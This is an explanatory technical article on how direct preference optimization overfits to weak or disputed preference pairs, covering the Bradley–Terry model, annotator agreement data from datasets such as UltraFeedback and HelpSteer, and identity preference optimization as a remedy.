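# Overfitting to weak preferences in preference data and its effect on open-ended generation

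## Preference data, preference strength and direct preference optimization

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has trained it to reproduce example responses. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of response annotators prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert answers.

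Many of these comparisons are close calls, and the usual training methods treat them the same as clear ones. A model can then learn incidental details of the close calls, which makes it better at predicting which response an annotator chose but worse at writing responses itself.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, use the question of how to relieve work stress to illustrate the difference between close and clear preference pairs. In the close pair, the better response recommends hiking, cycling and other outdoor sports at the weekend and has a reward of 0.9, while the worse response recommends stretching during work breaks and has a reward of 0.8. In the clear pair, the worse response recommends drinking more alcohol and has a reward of 0.1.

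It is fairly obvious what a model should learn from the alcohol pair, but less clear what it should learn from the pair comparing hiking with stretching. It might learn that outdoor sport is the better advice, which is slightly true at most. But the hiking response is also five words longer and mentions nature, and nothing in the pair rules out either of those as the reason it won. Sun and colleagues warn that narrow differences of this kind can lead models to "overfit to weak or conflicting preference signals".

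### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for winning) and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for losing). Preference strength is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. A preference is weak when the two responses are close in quality or annotators disagree about them. A standard preference pair does not record preference strength.

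To get from winners and losers to numbers, most methods assume that every response has a reward $r(x, y)$, a single score for how good it is, and that the difference in rewards fixes how often annotators prefer one response to the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The hiking and stretching responses differ by 0.1, which gives 0.525, so under the model about 475 of a thousand annotators would choose stretching. A dataset seldom shows this near-even split because it often contains only one comparison per prompt, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser,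 2026) notes.

A reward model is a neural network that learns $r$ from preference pairs. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, which shrinks as the network scores the chosen response further above the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method of preference training, developers train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

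### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a fixed copy of the language model, normally the one that came out of SFT, and a positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

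$$\log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The best model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response.

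The trick is to solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(x, y) = \beta\,[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)]$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward $Z(x)$ term is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the probabilities of the two responses:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[c(y_w) - c(y_l)]\big), \qquad c(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

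Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $c(y)$ is the change in its log-probability of response $y$ relative to the reference model. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. The term $\beta\,[c(y_w) - c(y_l)]$ is the implicit reward gap between the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1. Since training began, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen from −120 to −115, and that of the rejected response has fallen from −118 to −125. The changes are +5 and −7, so the implicit reward gap is 0.1 × (5 + 7) = 1.2. The model's implied probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(1.2)$, or 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. The gap and the loss depend only on the difference between the two changes, so they would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen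 by 5 and the rejected response's by 17.

Before the first training step the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has an implicit reward gap of 0 and a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma$ of the negative gap, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.23 once the gap has reached 1.2. This factor depends on how far the model has already separated the two responses, not on how much they differ in quality. Khorasani and colleagues describe the DPO loss as using the direction of a preference but ignoring its strength. At the first step, a preference for hiking over stretching counts as much as a preference for any sensible advice over alcohol. Several later methods add preference strength to the loss, either as a target margin, which is subtracted from the gap inside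 the loss, or as a pair weight, which multiplies the pair's whole loss.

### Four measures of preference strength

Any such method needs a numerical measure of preference strength, and the literature uses at least four. Researchers tend to call all of them "margin", or "difficulty" when the value is small, which makes their results easy to misread.

- Annotators can state the strength themselves. In MultiPref, a dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), annotators mark each preference as clear or slight. Khorasani and colleagues work with HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and encode each preference as a direction plus an ordinal level of strength.
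- The rating gap is the difference between the scores that the dataset gives to the chosen and the rejected response. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, use it as their definition of difficulty. It costs nothing to compute, because the scores come with the data.
- A separate reward model can score both responses, and the difference between its scores is a third measure. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, call it the explicit reward margin.
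- The implicit reward gap comes from the language model in training, or from a smaller model that has been through DPO. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), a difficult pair is one for which this gap is small.

The first three measures stay fixed while the language model trains. The implicit reward gap changes, and it depends as much on the model as on the pair. Before the first update, even a pair with a very large rating gap has an implicit reward gap of zero, so by this measure it is as "difficult" as a pair of near-duplicates.

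The measures agree only loosely once training is under way. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, plotted reward-model gaps against implicit reward gaps for UltraFeedback, the dataset most used in this field, and found a weak correlation. Pairs with a high implicit gap covered a broad range of reward-model gaps, including strongly negative ones, where the reward model scored the rejected response higher. Implicit gaps from a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model correlated strongly, so the mismatch is probably not just noise in the implicit measure. Two reward models can also disagree. Deng and colleagues took pairs chosen for their large gap under one strong reward model, and many of them were ambiguous under a second reward model of similar standing.

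The reward-model gap and the implicit gap can differ in sign as well as size. Huang and colleagues describe a pair with a reward-model gap of +6.2 and an implicit gap of −5.5. The language model correctly ranked the right answer higher, while the reward model scored it lower. Sorting the data by reward-model gap would have placed this pair among the strongest preferences in the set.

There is no neutral way to choose among the four measures. In *ResponseRank*, annotators' own statements of preference strength helped little, although they seem the most direct evidence. A reward model that used their "slight" and "clear" labels gained 0.6 percentage points on a standard test, which was not statistically significant, whereas one that used the agreement among four annotators gained 3.0. The paper attributes the weak result to noise in self-reports and to the uneven numbers of slight and clear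 labels, which left fewer comparisons to learn from. Rating gaps reflect the quirks of whoever gave the ratings. A study should therefore state which measure it used, and a finding about pairs that are weak on one measure should not be treated as a finding about pairs that are weak on another.

Deng and colleagues give low priority to preference pairs with small implicit reward gaps, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* selects those pairs. Both report good results from about a tenth of the data.

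### How common weak pairs are in UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers mostly use a reduced edition for DPO, with about 61,000 pairs of one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

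Cui and colleagues deliberately mixed strong and weak models so that the responses would differ, but many pairs are still close in rating. Pang and colleagues write in a histogram caption that about half of the pairs have a rating gap below 1.0, but their own counts suggest a lower figure. They count a pair as difficult if its gap is below a threshold. Of 61,000 pairs, 7,387 (12%) are difficult at their default threshold of 0.5, 18,653 (31%) at 1, and 30,653 (50%) at 1.5. The caption's "half" therefore fits a threshold of 1.5 better than 1.0, possibly because it includes pairs with a gap of exactly 1.0.

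Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, report that GPT-4 rated the two responses equally in about 17% of pairs. This share can exceed the 12% that Pang and colleagues find below 0.5 because Nath and colleagues train on a different edition of the dataset, cleaned by the company Argilla, with scores from 1 to 10. The share of weak pairs in "UltraFeedback" thus ranges from an eighth to a half, depending on the edition and the cutoff, and even an eighth is too large to ignore.

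Model-based measures give a similar impression. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over UltraFeedback and three other general datasets. It scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs will reflect mistakes by the reward model and others label errors, but Djuhera and colleagues also suspect that some contain nearly identical responses.

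Many newer experiments keep only the prompts. Sun and colleagues, for instance, sample five new responses per prompt from the model they are about to train, score them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and pair the highest with the lowest. Pairing the extremes widens the gap in ArmoRM scores, so the percentages above do not apply to such data.

### Scoring open-ended text

Open-ended generation means writing a response to a prompt that has no single correct answer, such as a request for advice, an explanation or a story. Researchers therefore use another language model to judge the responses. Three benchmarks appear throughout this literature.

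AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge compares the tested model's response with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the tested model's response, and a length-controlled version corrects for the advantage that longer answers tend to have. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, but it uses 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and its baseline responses come from an early version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn conversations, and the judge scores each response out of 10.

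Win rates depend heavily on the judge. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO, Sun and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 46.8% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while Pang and colleagues report 19.5% with the newer GPT-4.1. The two trained models may not be identical, but the 27-point difference is much larger than the improvement either group claims for its method, so comparing win rates across papers would be a mistake. GPT-4 also supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, and its successors do the judging, so any feature of a response that these models all rate highly would raise the win rate whether or not human readers liked it.

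RewardBench instead tests how well a model judges ready-made pairs of responses, and its score reflects how often the model gives the better response the higher reward. A language model trained with DPO can take this test through its implicit reward, without generating any text. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, call this discriminative performance and measure it on RewardBench and on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They measure generative performance by win rates, including those on AlpacaEval 2. Plain classification accuracy counts every pair equally, so a model earns as much credit for ranking hiking above stretching as for ranking it above alcohol.

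## Why labels on weak preferences are less reliable

Annotators are more likely to pick the worse response when the two responses are close in quality. Suppose response A has a reward 0.2 higher than response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 55 of 100 annotators would prefer A and 45 would prefer B. With a reward gap of 2, the split would be about 88 to 12.

At the start of training, a reversed label pushes the language model as hard in the wrong direction as a correct label pushes it in the right one, so the two cancel. In each set of 100 labels, correct labels outnumber reversed ones by 10 for the small gap and by 76 for the large one. The two sets cost the same to collect, but the large-gap set pushes the model nearly eight times as far in the right direction.

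The surplus of 10 can also reverse by chance. The number of labels for A has a standard deviation of about 5, so roughly one batch in seven would have a majority for B. With a gap of 2, this almost never happens.

| Reward gap | Correct labels in 100 | Surplus over reversed labels | Chance that two annotators agree | Chance that a majority of three is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 | 10 | 50.5% | 57% |
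| 1 | 73 | 46 | 61% | 82% |
| 2 | 88 | 76 | 79% | 96% |

Adding annotators helps least on close pairs, where labels are least reliable. A vote among three annotators raises accuracy by 8 percentage points when the true reward gap between two responses is 2, but by only 2 points when the gap is 0.2. The table includes an agreement column because nobody can observe the true reward gap, but studies of human annotators do report how often two people chose the same response. For a close pair, that figure is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

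### Measured agreement on close and clear pairs

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports how often two researchers agreed on which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human's. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the original disagreement therefore probably came from details one researcher had missed, although people who discuss a question also tend to converge.

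In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, taking a majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the comparisons had been equally hard and the researchers always right, three independent votes would have reached 81%. A mixture of clear and nearly even pairs would produce a smaller gain like this one, but the researchers' own inconsistency also reduced it. The study found that the reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but that leaving them out made it less accurate.

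*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023), the paper on Meta's open models, reports reward-model accuracy by how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. Annotators had to choose a response and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model matched 80.7% of the labels in the strongest category, 67.5% and 60.9% in the next two, and 54.7% in the weakest. On safety comparisons, a separate safety reward model matched 94.3% of the labels in the strongest category and 55.3% in the weakest.

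The 54.7% accuracy alone cannot show whether the labels or the reward model are at fault. Even a reward model that gave every response its exact true reward would match only 55% of the labels on pairs with a gap of 0.2, because only 55% of those labels are right. Touvron and colleagues also report that human annotators agreed more often on distinct responses than on similar ones, so the labels must account for at least part of the decline in accuracy.

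*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had new annotators judge existing pairs from general preference data, and they matched the original label 59% of the time. This is close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues reported with their own annotators in 2022. If every pair had the same reward gap, 59% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 0.9.

Label reliability also depends on the type of task. Djuhera and colleagues ran an independent reward model over several datasets, and its scores contradicted fewer labels in a collection of coding pairs than in the general datasets. They suggest that missing features and syntax errors make the better program easier to spot. Advice and stories seldom contain errors that show so clearly which response is better.

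Two people might disagree because their tastes differ. Asking the same person twice rules out that explanation, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test that did this. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair written with access to stored facts about them and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better".

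With so few comparisons, the 15-point difference could well be chance, and a switch to "about the same" presumably counted as a change of mind. The direction still fits the older results, and the researchers then used only the "much better" pairs. On those pairs, a language model judge matched the participants' choices only 59.6% of the time, so a model annotator may not reproduce even a clear human preference.

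### Collecting and filtering HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful procedure than the usual single label per pair. Three to five annotators, hired through Scale AI, judged each prompt and its two responses. They first scored each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The dataset records this preference as a number from −3 to 3, with no zero for a tie. Annotators could avoid choosing only by declaring both responses invalid, which the guidelines reserve for egregious failures.

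The guidelines define "slightly better" as a minor difference or a matter of personal preference. Two responses that differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions should not get this label, so a weak preference in this dataset is largely a judgment about clarity, formatting and taste.

The team measured agreement with a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the quadratic weighting penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1. Kappa for the raw labels was 0.489, which the team called moderate.

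The team then filtered the data twice. For each task, they kept the three annotations closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They discarded the 10% of tasks in which these three spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. A further 22% of samples had a rounded average of zero, for instance because the labels were −1, −1 and 1. The team dropped these too, reasoning that a near-zero average indicates low confidence and could add noise to training. This raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

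The high kappa of 0.878 reflects the filters more than the annotators. Suppose three retained annotations disagree about which response is better. If they include scores such as −1 and 2, which are three points apart, the first filter removes the pair. If they contain only −1s and 1s, their average is ±1/3, which rounds to zero, and the second filter removes the pair. Every surviving pair with three annotations is therefore unanimous about which response is better. The annotators' disagreements are in the discarded data, so a model trained on the final version is not exposed to them.

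The same filter complicates a recent test by Khorasani and colleagues, which used preference labels from HelpSteer3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*) collected and filtered those labels by the same rules, with a final kappa of 0.890 across more than 40,000 samples. Khorasani and colleagues set one annotator aside, kept the cases in which the others agreed on direction, and checked whether the annotator they had set aside agreed too. That annotator agreed in 96.35% of cases when the others' average preference was weak, and in 100% when it was medium or strong.

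The 100% figure does not show that strong labels are more reliable, because the filter guarantees it. If one annotator dissented with −1 and the other two labels averaged more than 1.5, the labels would span at least three points and the filter would remove the sample. The only dissent that could survive was one slight preference against two slight preferences the other way. The paper states that its rates hold only where the other annotators agree and do not imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3.

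HelpSteer3 also gives a reason to doubt that annotators' labels measure preference strength consistently. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the general, science and coding tasks, mostly gave labels near 2 or −2. Annotators from another vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual tasks, and their average labels cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to be more decisive, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality. If the first explanation is right, annotators from one vendor could label a response "slightly better" when those from another would label it "better".

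### Forced choice and hidden ties

HelpSteer2-Preference gave annotators six ordinary options, none of which was a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out ties to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder at differences that seem minor. There is some evidence that this worked. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. If all those pairs had been true ties and the annotators had tossed coins, all three would have agreed only 25% of the time.

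An annotator who has no preference between two responses must still pick one. With one annotator per pair, that choice is indistinguishable from a real slight preference. Requiring three annotators to agree removes some ties, but a quarter of them come out unanimous by chance and enter the training set as weak preferences. Labels on small but real differences are not much more reliable. At a reward gap of 0.2, three annotators agree about 26% of the time, and their unanimous label is correct in about 65% of those cases.

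Annotators who are indifferent between two responses do not choose at random. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators should prefer the shorter response when all else is equal, so three of them can agree on a tied pair just by following the rule. The resulting error is systematic, so adding more annotators will not average it out.

When two responses are close in quality, their order may also sway annotators. They rated the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have happened to write the second response more often, or that the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression. Based on their overall figures, the second response won roughly 56% of the slight preferences and 52% of the stronger ones. If the second response were generally better, we would expect its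 advantage to be at least as large among the stronger preferences, so the pattern fits a reading-order effect somewhat better. This is not proof, because both explanations could be true.

When annotators can declare a tie, they sometimes do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were "about the same". Nath and colleagues found a similar share in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated 17% of pairs equally. Annotators who use the "negligibly better/unsure" label in *Llama 2* still have to choose one response, but the label flags pairs where that choice means little.

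### Strong but opposite views

So far a "wrong" label has meant one that departs from a true ranking shared by everybody. That assumption is often false. Suppose that four annotators judge a pair on the HelpSteer scale and their labels average zero. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- The responses are equally good, and the annotators, who had to choose, split 1, 1, −1, −1.
- One response is better, but two annotators were careless and missed a factual error in the other.
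- The labels are 3, 3, −3, −3, because two readers wanted a brief answer and two wanted a thorough one.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the share of people who prefer each response, so it assigns a reward gap of zero whenever annotators split evenly, whether the responses are equally good, some annotators missed an error, or they disagree about length. These cases need different handling when the dataset is built. A tie offers little to learn, and better checking would correct a missed error. But checking would not settle a dispute over length, and a thousand more annotators might still split evenly. Collecting more labels reduces random error, but it leaves a real difference in taste unchanged and makes it easier to see.

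Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common such disputes are. They obtained the individual annotations behind MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, including pairs that the published version leaves out. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about the better response and at least one held more than a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators stated significant preferences for opposite responses.

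Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed, and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Verbosity was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed to 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, ambiguity in the prompt to 20% and 22%, and aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%. Errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed or judged less serious, contributed to 14% and 24%. The percentages are rough, because they come from the researchers' interpretations of about 50 pairs per dataset, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes. Still, they conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that conclusion would hold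 even if the counts were fairly far off.

Treating these disputes as noise causes practical problems. A majority vote trains the model to treat the minority's preferred style as worse. Dropping the pair avoids this but discards evidence about open-ended requests, especially creative writing, where Zhang and colleagues found that preferences often differ. A label of "50% likely to be preferred" keeps the pair but doesn't show that half the readers strongly disliked each response. All three approaches lose the information that the prompt has more than one good answer, or that the model should have asked what the user wanted.

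Standard reward models lose information about annotator disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small reward gap could identify pairs on which annotators significantly disagreed, using a score where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label did not fix the problem.

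The alternative model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward, so a divisive response can have the same average as a dull one but a wider spread. It scored 0.615 and 0.582 at detecting disputes, which is a modest improvement but still far from dependable. It was also just as accurate as the standard models at predicting which response annotators chose.

Language models acting as judges also pick a winner about as often when annotators disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and in 73.1% of pairs on which the annotators agreed. It also picked a winner in 42.6% of pairs that most annotators had called ties. In WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts to which one of the models had replied by asking for clarification. The judge marked that model down in five of them.

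## How a binary label on a weak preference becomes overfitting

Suppose 55% of annotators would prefer response A to response B, but the dataset records only one vote, for A. The DPO loss on this pair is $-\log \sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the implicit reward gap between A and B. This loss keeps falling as $g$ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

The loss would behave differently if many annotators labelled the same pair. A share $p$ of them would choose A and the rest would choose B, so the average loss would be

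$$L(g) = -p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-g)$$

Differentiating gives a slope of $\sigma(g) - p$. The loss stops falling when the model's implied probability equals the share of annotators who prefer A, and solving $\sigma(g) = p$ for the gap gives

$$g^* = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a 55% preference, the best gap is 0.2. A single label amounts to setting $p = 1$, which makes the best gap infinite. The table compares the two cases, with $\beta = 0.1$.

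| Implicit reward gap | Loss on the one recorded label | Average loss over many annotators (55% prefer A) | Gradient factor $\sigma(-g)$ | Odds of A over B, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.693 | 0.50 | × 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.688 | 0.45 | × 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.763 | 0.27 | × 22,000 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.399 | 0.047 | × 10 trillion |

As the gap grows from 0.2 to 3, the training loss drops from 0.60 to 0.05, so training appears to be going well, but the average loss across annotators doubles. This is ordinary overfitting, because the model gets better at predicting the label in the training data and worse at predicting the labels other people would have given.

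The odds in the last column come from dividing the gap by $\beta$, which gives the amount that the log-probability of A must gain on that of B. A gap of 0.2 requires a gain of 2, which multiplies the odds by $e^2$, and a gap of 3 requires a gain of 30, which multiplies them by $e^{30}$. The second figure is less extreme than it looks, because these are the odds between two exact strings of text. If each response has 200 tokens, a total change of 30 spread evenly over all 400 tokens is 0.075 per token, which changes each token's probability by about 8%. But a model that makes many small shifts in the same direction will probably make them on other prompts too, even if it learned them from a preference that was close to a coin flip.

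### Why the penalty does not hold the gap back

The penalty for moving away from the reference model does not stop the gap from growing. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They consider a family of objectives in which the model maximizes the average of $\Psi(q)$ minus the penalty, where $q$ is the probability that its response beats a comparison response and $\Psi$ is a non-decreasing function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(q) = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$.

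This function is almost straight near 0.5 and goes to infinity as it approaches 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, even though the second change affects the verdict of fewer than one annotator in a hundred. At 100% the gain is infinite and outweighs any finite penalty, so the model that maximizes the objective gives the losing response zero probability for any value of $\beta$.

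This can also happen with weak preferences, because the model is trained on a sample of labels rather than the true share. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true 80% preference with only a few labels, all of which may favour the same response. Three labels would all favour the better response about half the time. A single label is always unanimous, so a 55% preference enters the loss as if it were 100%. In 45% of such cases the label favours the worse response, and the optimum then eliminates the better one.

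The same $\Psi$ applies to RLHF, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone to overfitting in practice. Its reward model would have to assign infinite rewards to fit the labels perfectly, and it doesn't, partly because developers regularize it. Because the rewards stay finite, the KL penalty can still outweigh them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

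The experiments are tiny. One has three possible responses and three labels: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO produced A every time at every penalty strength tested. There were no prompts or text, and each response had its own adjustable number, so training could change one number without changing the others. This shows that the argument is right about the end point of training, but it doesn't show how close a language model gets to that point.

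### Weak pairs and their share of the update

How hard a pair pushes on the model depends on the derivative of its loss. Since the derivative of $-\log \sigma(g)$ is $-\sigma(-g)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-g)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues interpret the factor $\sigma(-g)$ as a measure of how wrongly the implicit reward orders the two responses. This weighting makes sense when the labels are right, since it concentrates training on the model's mistakes. But when a label is little better than a coin flip, a large factor doesn't show whether the model or the annotator made the mistake.

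At a gap of 0.2, the factor is 0.45. That gap is exactly what a 55% preference warrants, so the average push over many annotators would be zero, but the single label still pushes at 90% of its starting strength. At a gap of 3, the factor falls to 0.047.

Take a dataset in which 12% of the pairs are weak, the share of UltraFeedback pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. At the start the weak pairs supply 12% of the total. If the strong pairs later reach a gap of 3 while the weak ones are still at 0.2, the weak pairs supply 56%. (The actual update also depends on the size of the bracket, which can be small when two responses are nearly identical.)

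This arithmetic assumes that weak pairs are slower to fit, which is plausible. The lesson of a strong pair, such as not recommending alcohol for stress, recurs in other pairs, so a training step on one also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the others. Weak pairs contradict each other, with outdoor exercise preferred to stretching in one pair and stretching preferred in another. Once the model has learned what the pairs have in common, it can reduce the remaining loss only by learning details peculiar to each pair. This is only a proposed mechanism, and confirming it would require measuring gradients on weak and strong pairs separately.

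### What limits the gap in practice

Developers usually run DPO for one to three epochs (passes through the data) with a low learning rate. In a single epoch, the model trains on each pair once, and one small step cannot change that pair's gap much. Most of the gap must therefore come from training on other pairs.

Sharing parameters across pairs also limits overfitting directly. For example, 100 pairs might all compare outdoor exercise with stretching, with 55 labels for exercise and 45 for stretching. A model that can respond only to that difference must use the same gap for all 100 pairs, and the gap that best fits the labels is 0.2. The pairs act as repeated labels for one another. The argument about infinite gaps holds in full only when every pair has its own parameters, as in the three-response experiment. A large language model falls somewhere in between, because it generalizes across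 pairs but can also memorize details of individual pairs if training goes on long enough.

A larger $\beta$ also limits the movement, even though it does not change the end point. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds by about 400 instead of 10 trillion, so the loss becomes small while the model is still fairly close to the reference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes $\beta$ as crucial for balancing over-optimization.

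Some theoretical work now accounts for early stopping. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse training after a finite number of steps, because the usual assumption of convergence doesn't match how language models are trained in practice. They find that generalization still decays as the noise rate rises, at a pace that depends on the distribution of the preference data and the number of samples.

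*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* has the most direct measurement of a growing gap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, on UltraFeedback for three epochs and tracked the implicit reward gap on validation pairs. Under DPO the gap rose gradually for two epochs and then sharply in the third, as the MT-Bench score fell. This fits the account above, but the model had not trained on the validation pairs, so the jump reflects a general inflation of its confidence more than memorization of individual labels. The plot also averages weak and strong pairs together, so it cannot show which drove the change.

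Limiting training to one epoch does not always prevent overfitting. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, then reversed 40% of the labels at random. A label that is right 60% of the time gives the model about as much information as a label on a 60% preference, so the dataset somewhat resembles one made up entirely of weak pairs. On these noisy labels, DPO's mean reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 onwards, compared with a steady 0.99 on clean labels. The drop occurred within the first epoch, since the model had processed only 6,400 of the 10,000 training examples by step 400. The partial recovery is hard to explain and suggests that the low point was at least partly due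 to chance.

The size of the harm varies a lot between experiments. *ROPO* (2024) cites earlier work in which a 10% increase in the noise rate cut DPO's win rate by as much as 30%. In the film-review experiment, reversing 40% of the labels did far less harm, probably because positive tone is easy to learn and almost every pair provides an example of it.

### A fixed target for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose to replace the unbounded $\Psi$ with the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$. The model then maximizes its average probability of beating a comparison response, minus the penalty. No preference can now contribute more than 1, so the penalty keeps its force. They call this identity preference optimization (IPO), and theoretical work continues to use it in this form, including *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026). In the notation used here, the loss on a pair is proportional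 to

$$\left(g - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Unlike DPO's loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows, this loss is lowest at a gap of 0.5 and pushes larger gaps back down. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 150, relative to the reference model.

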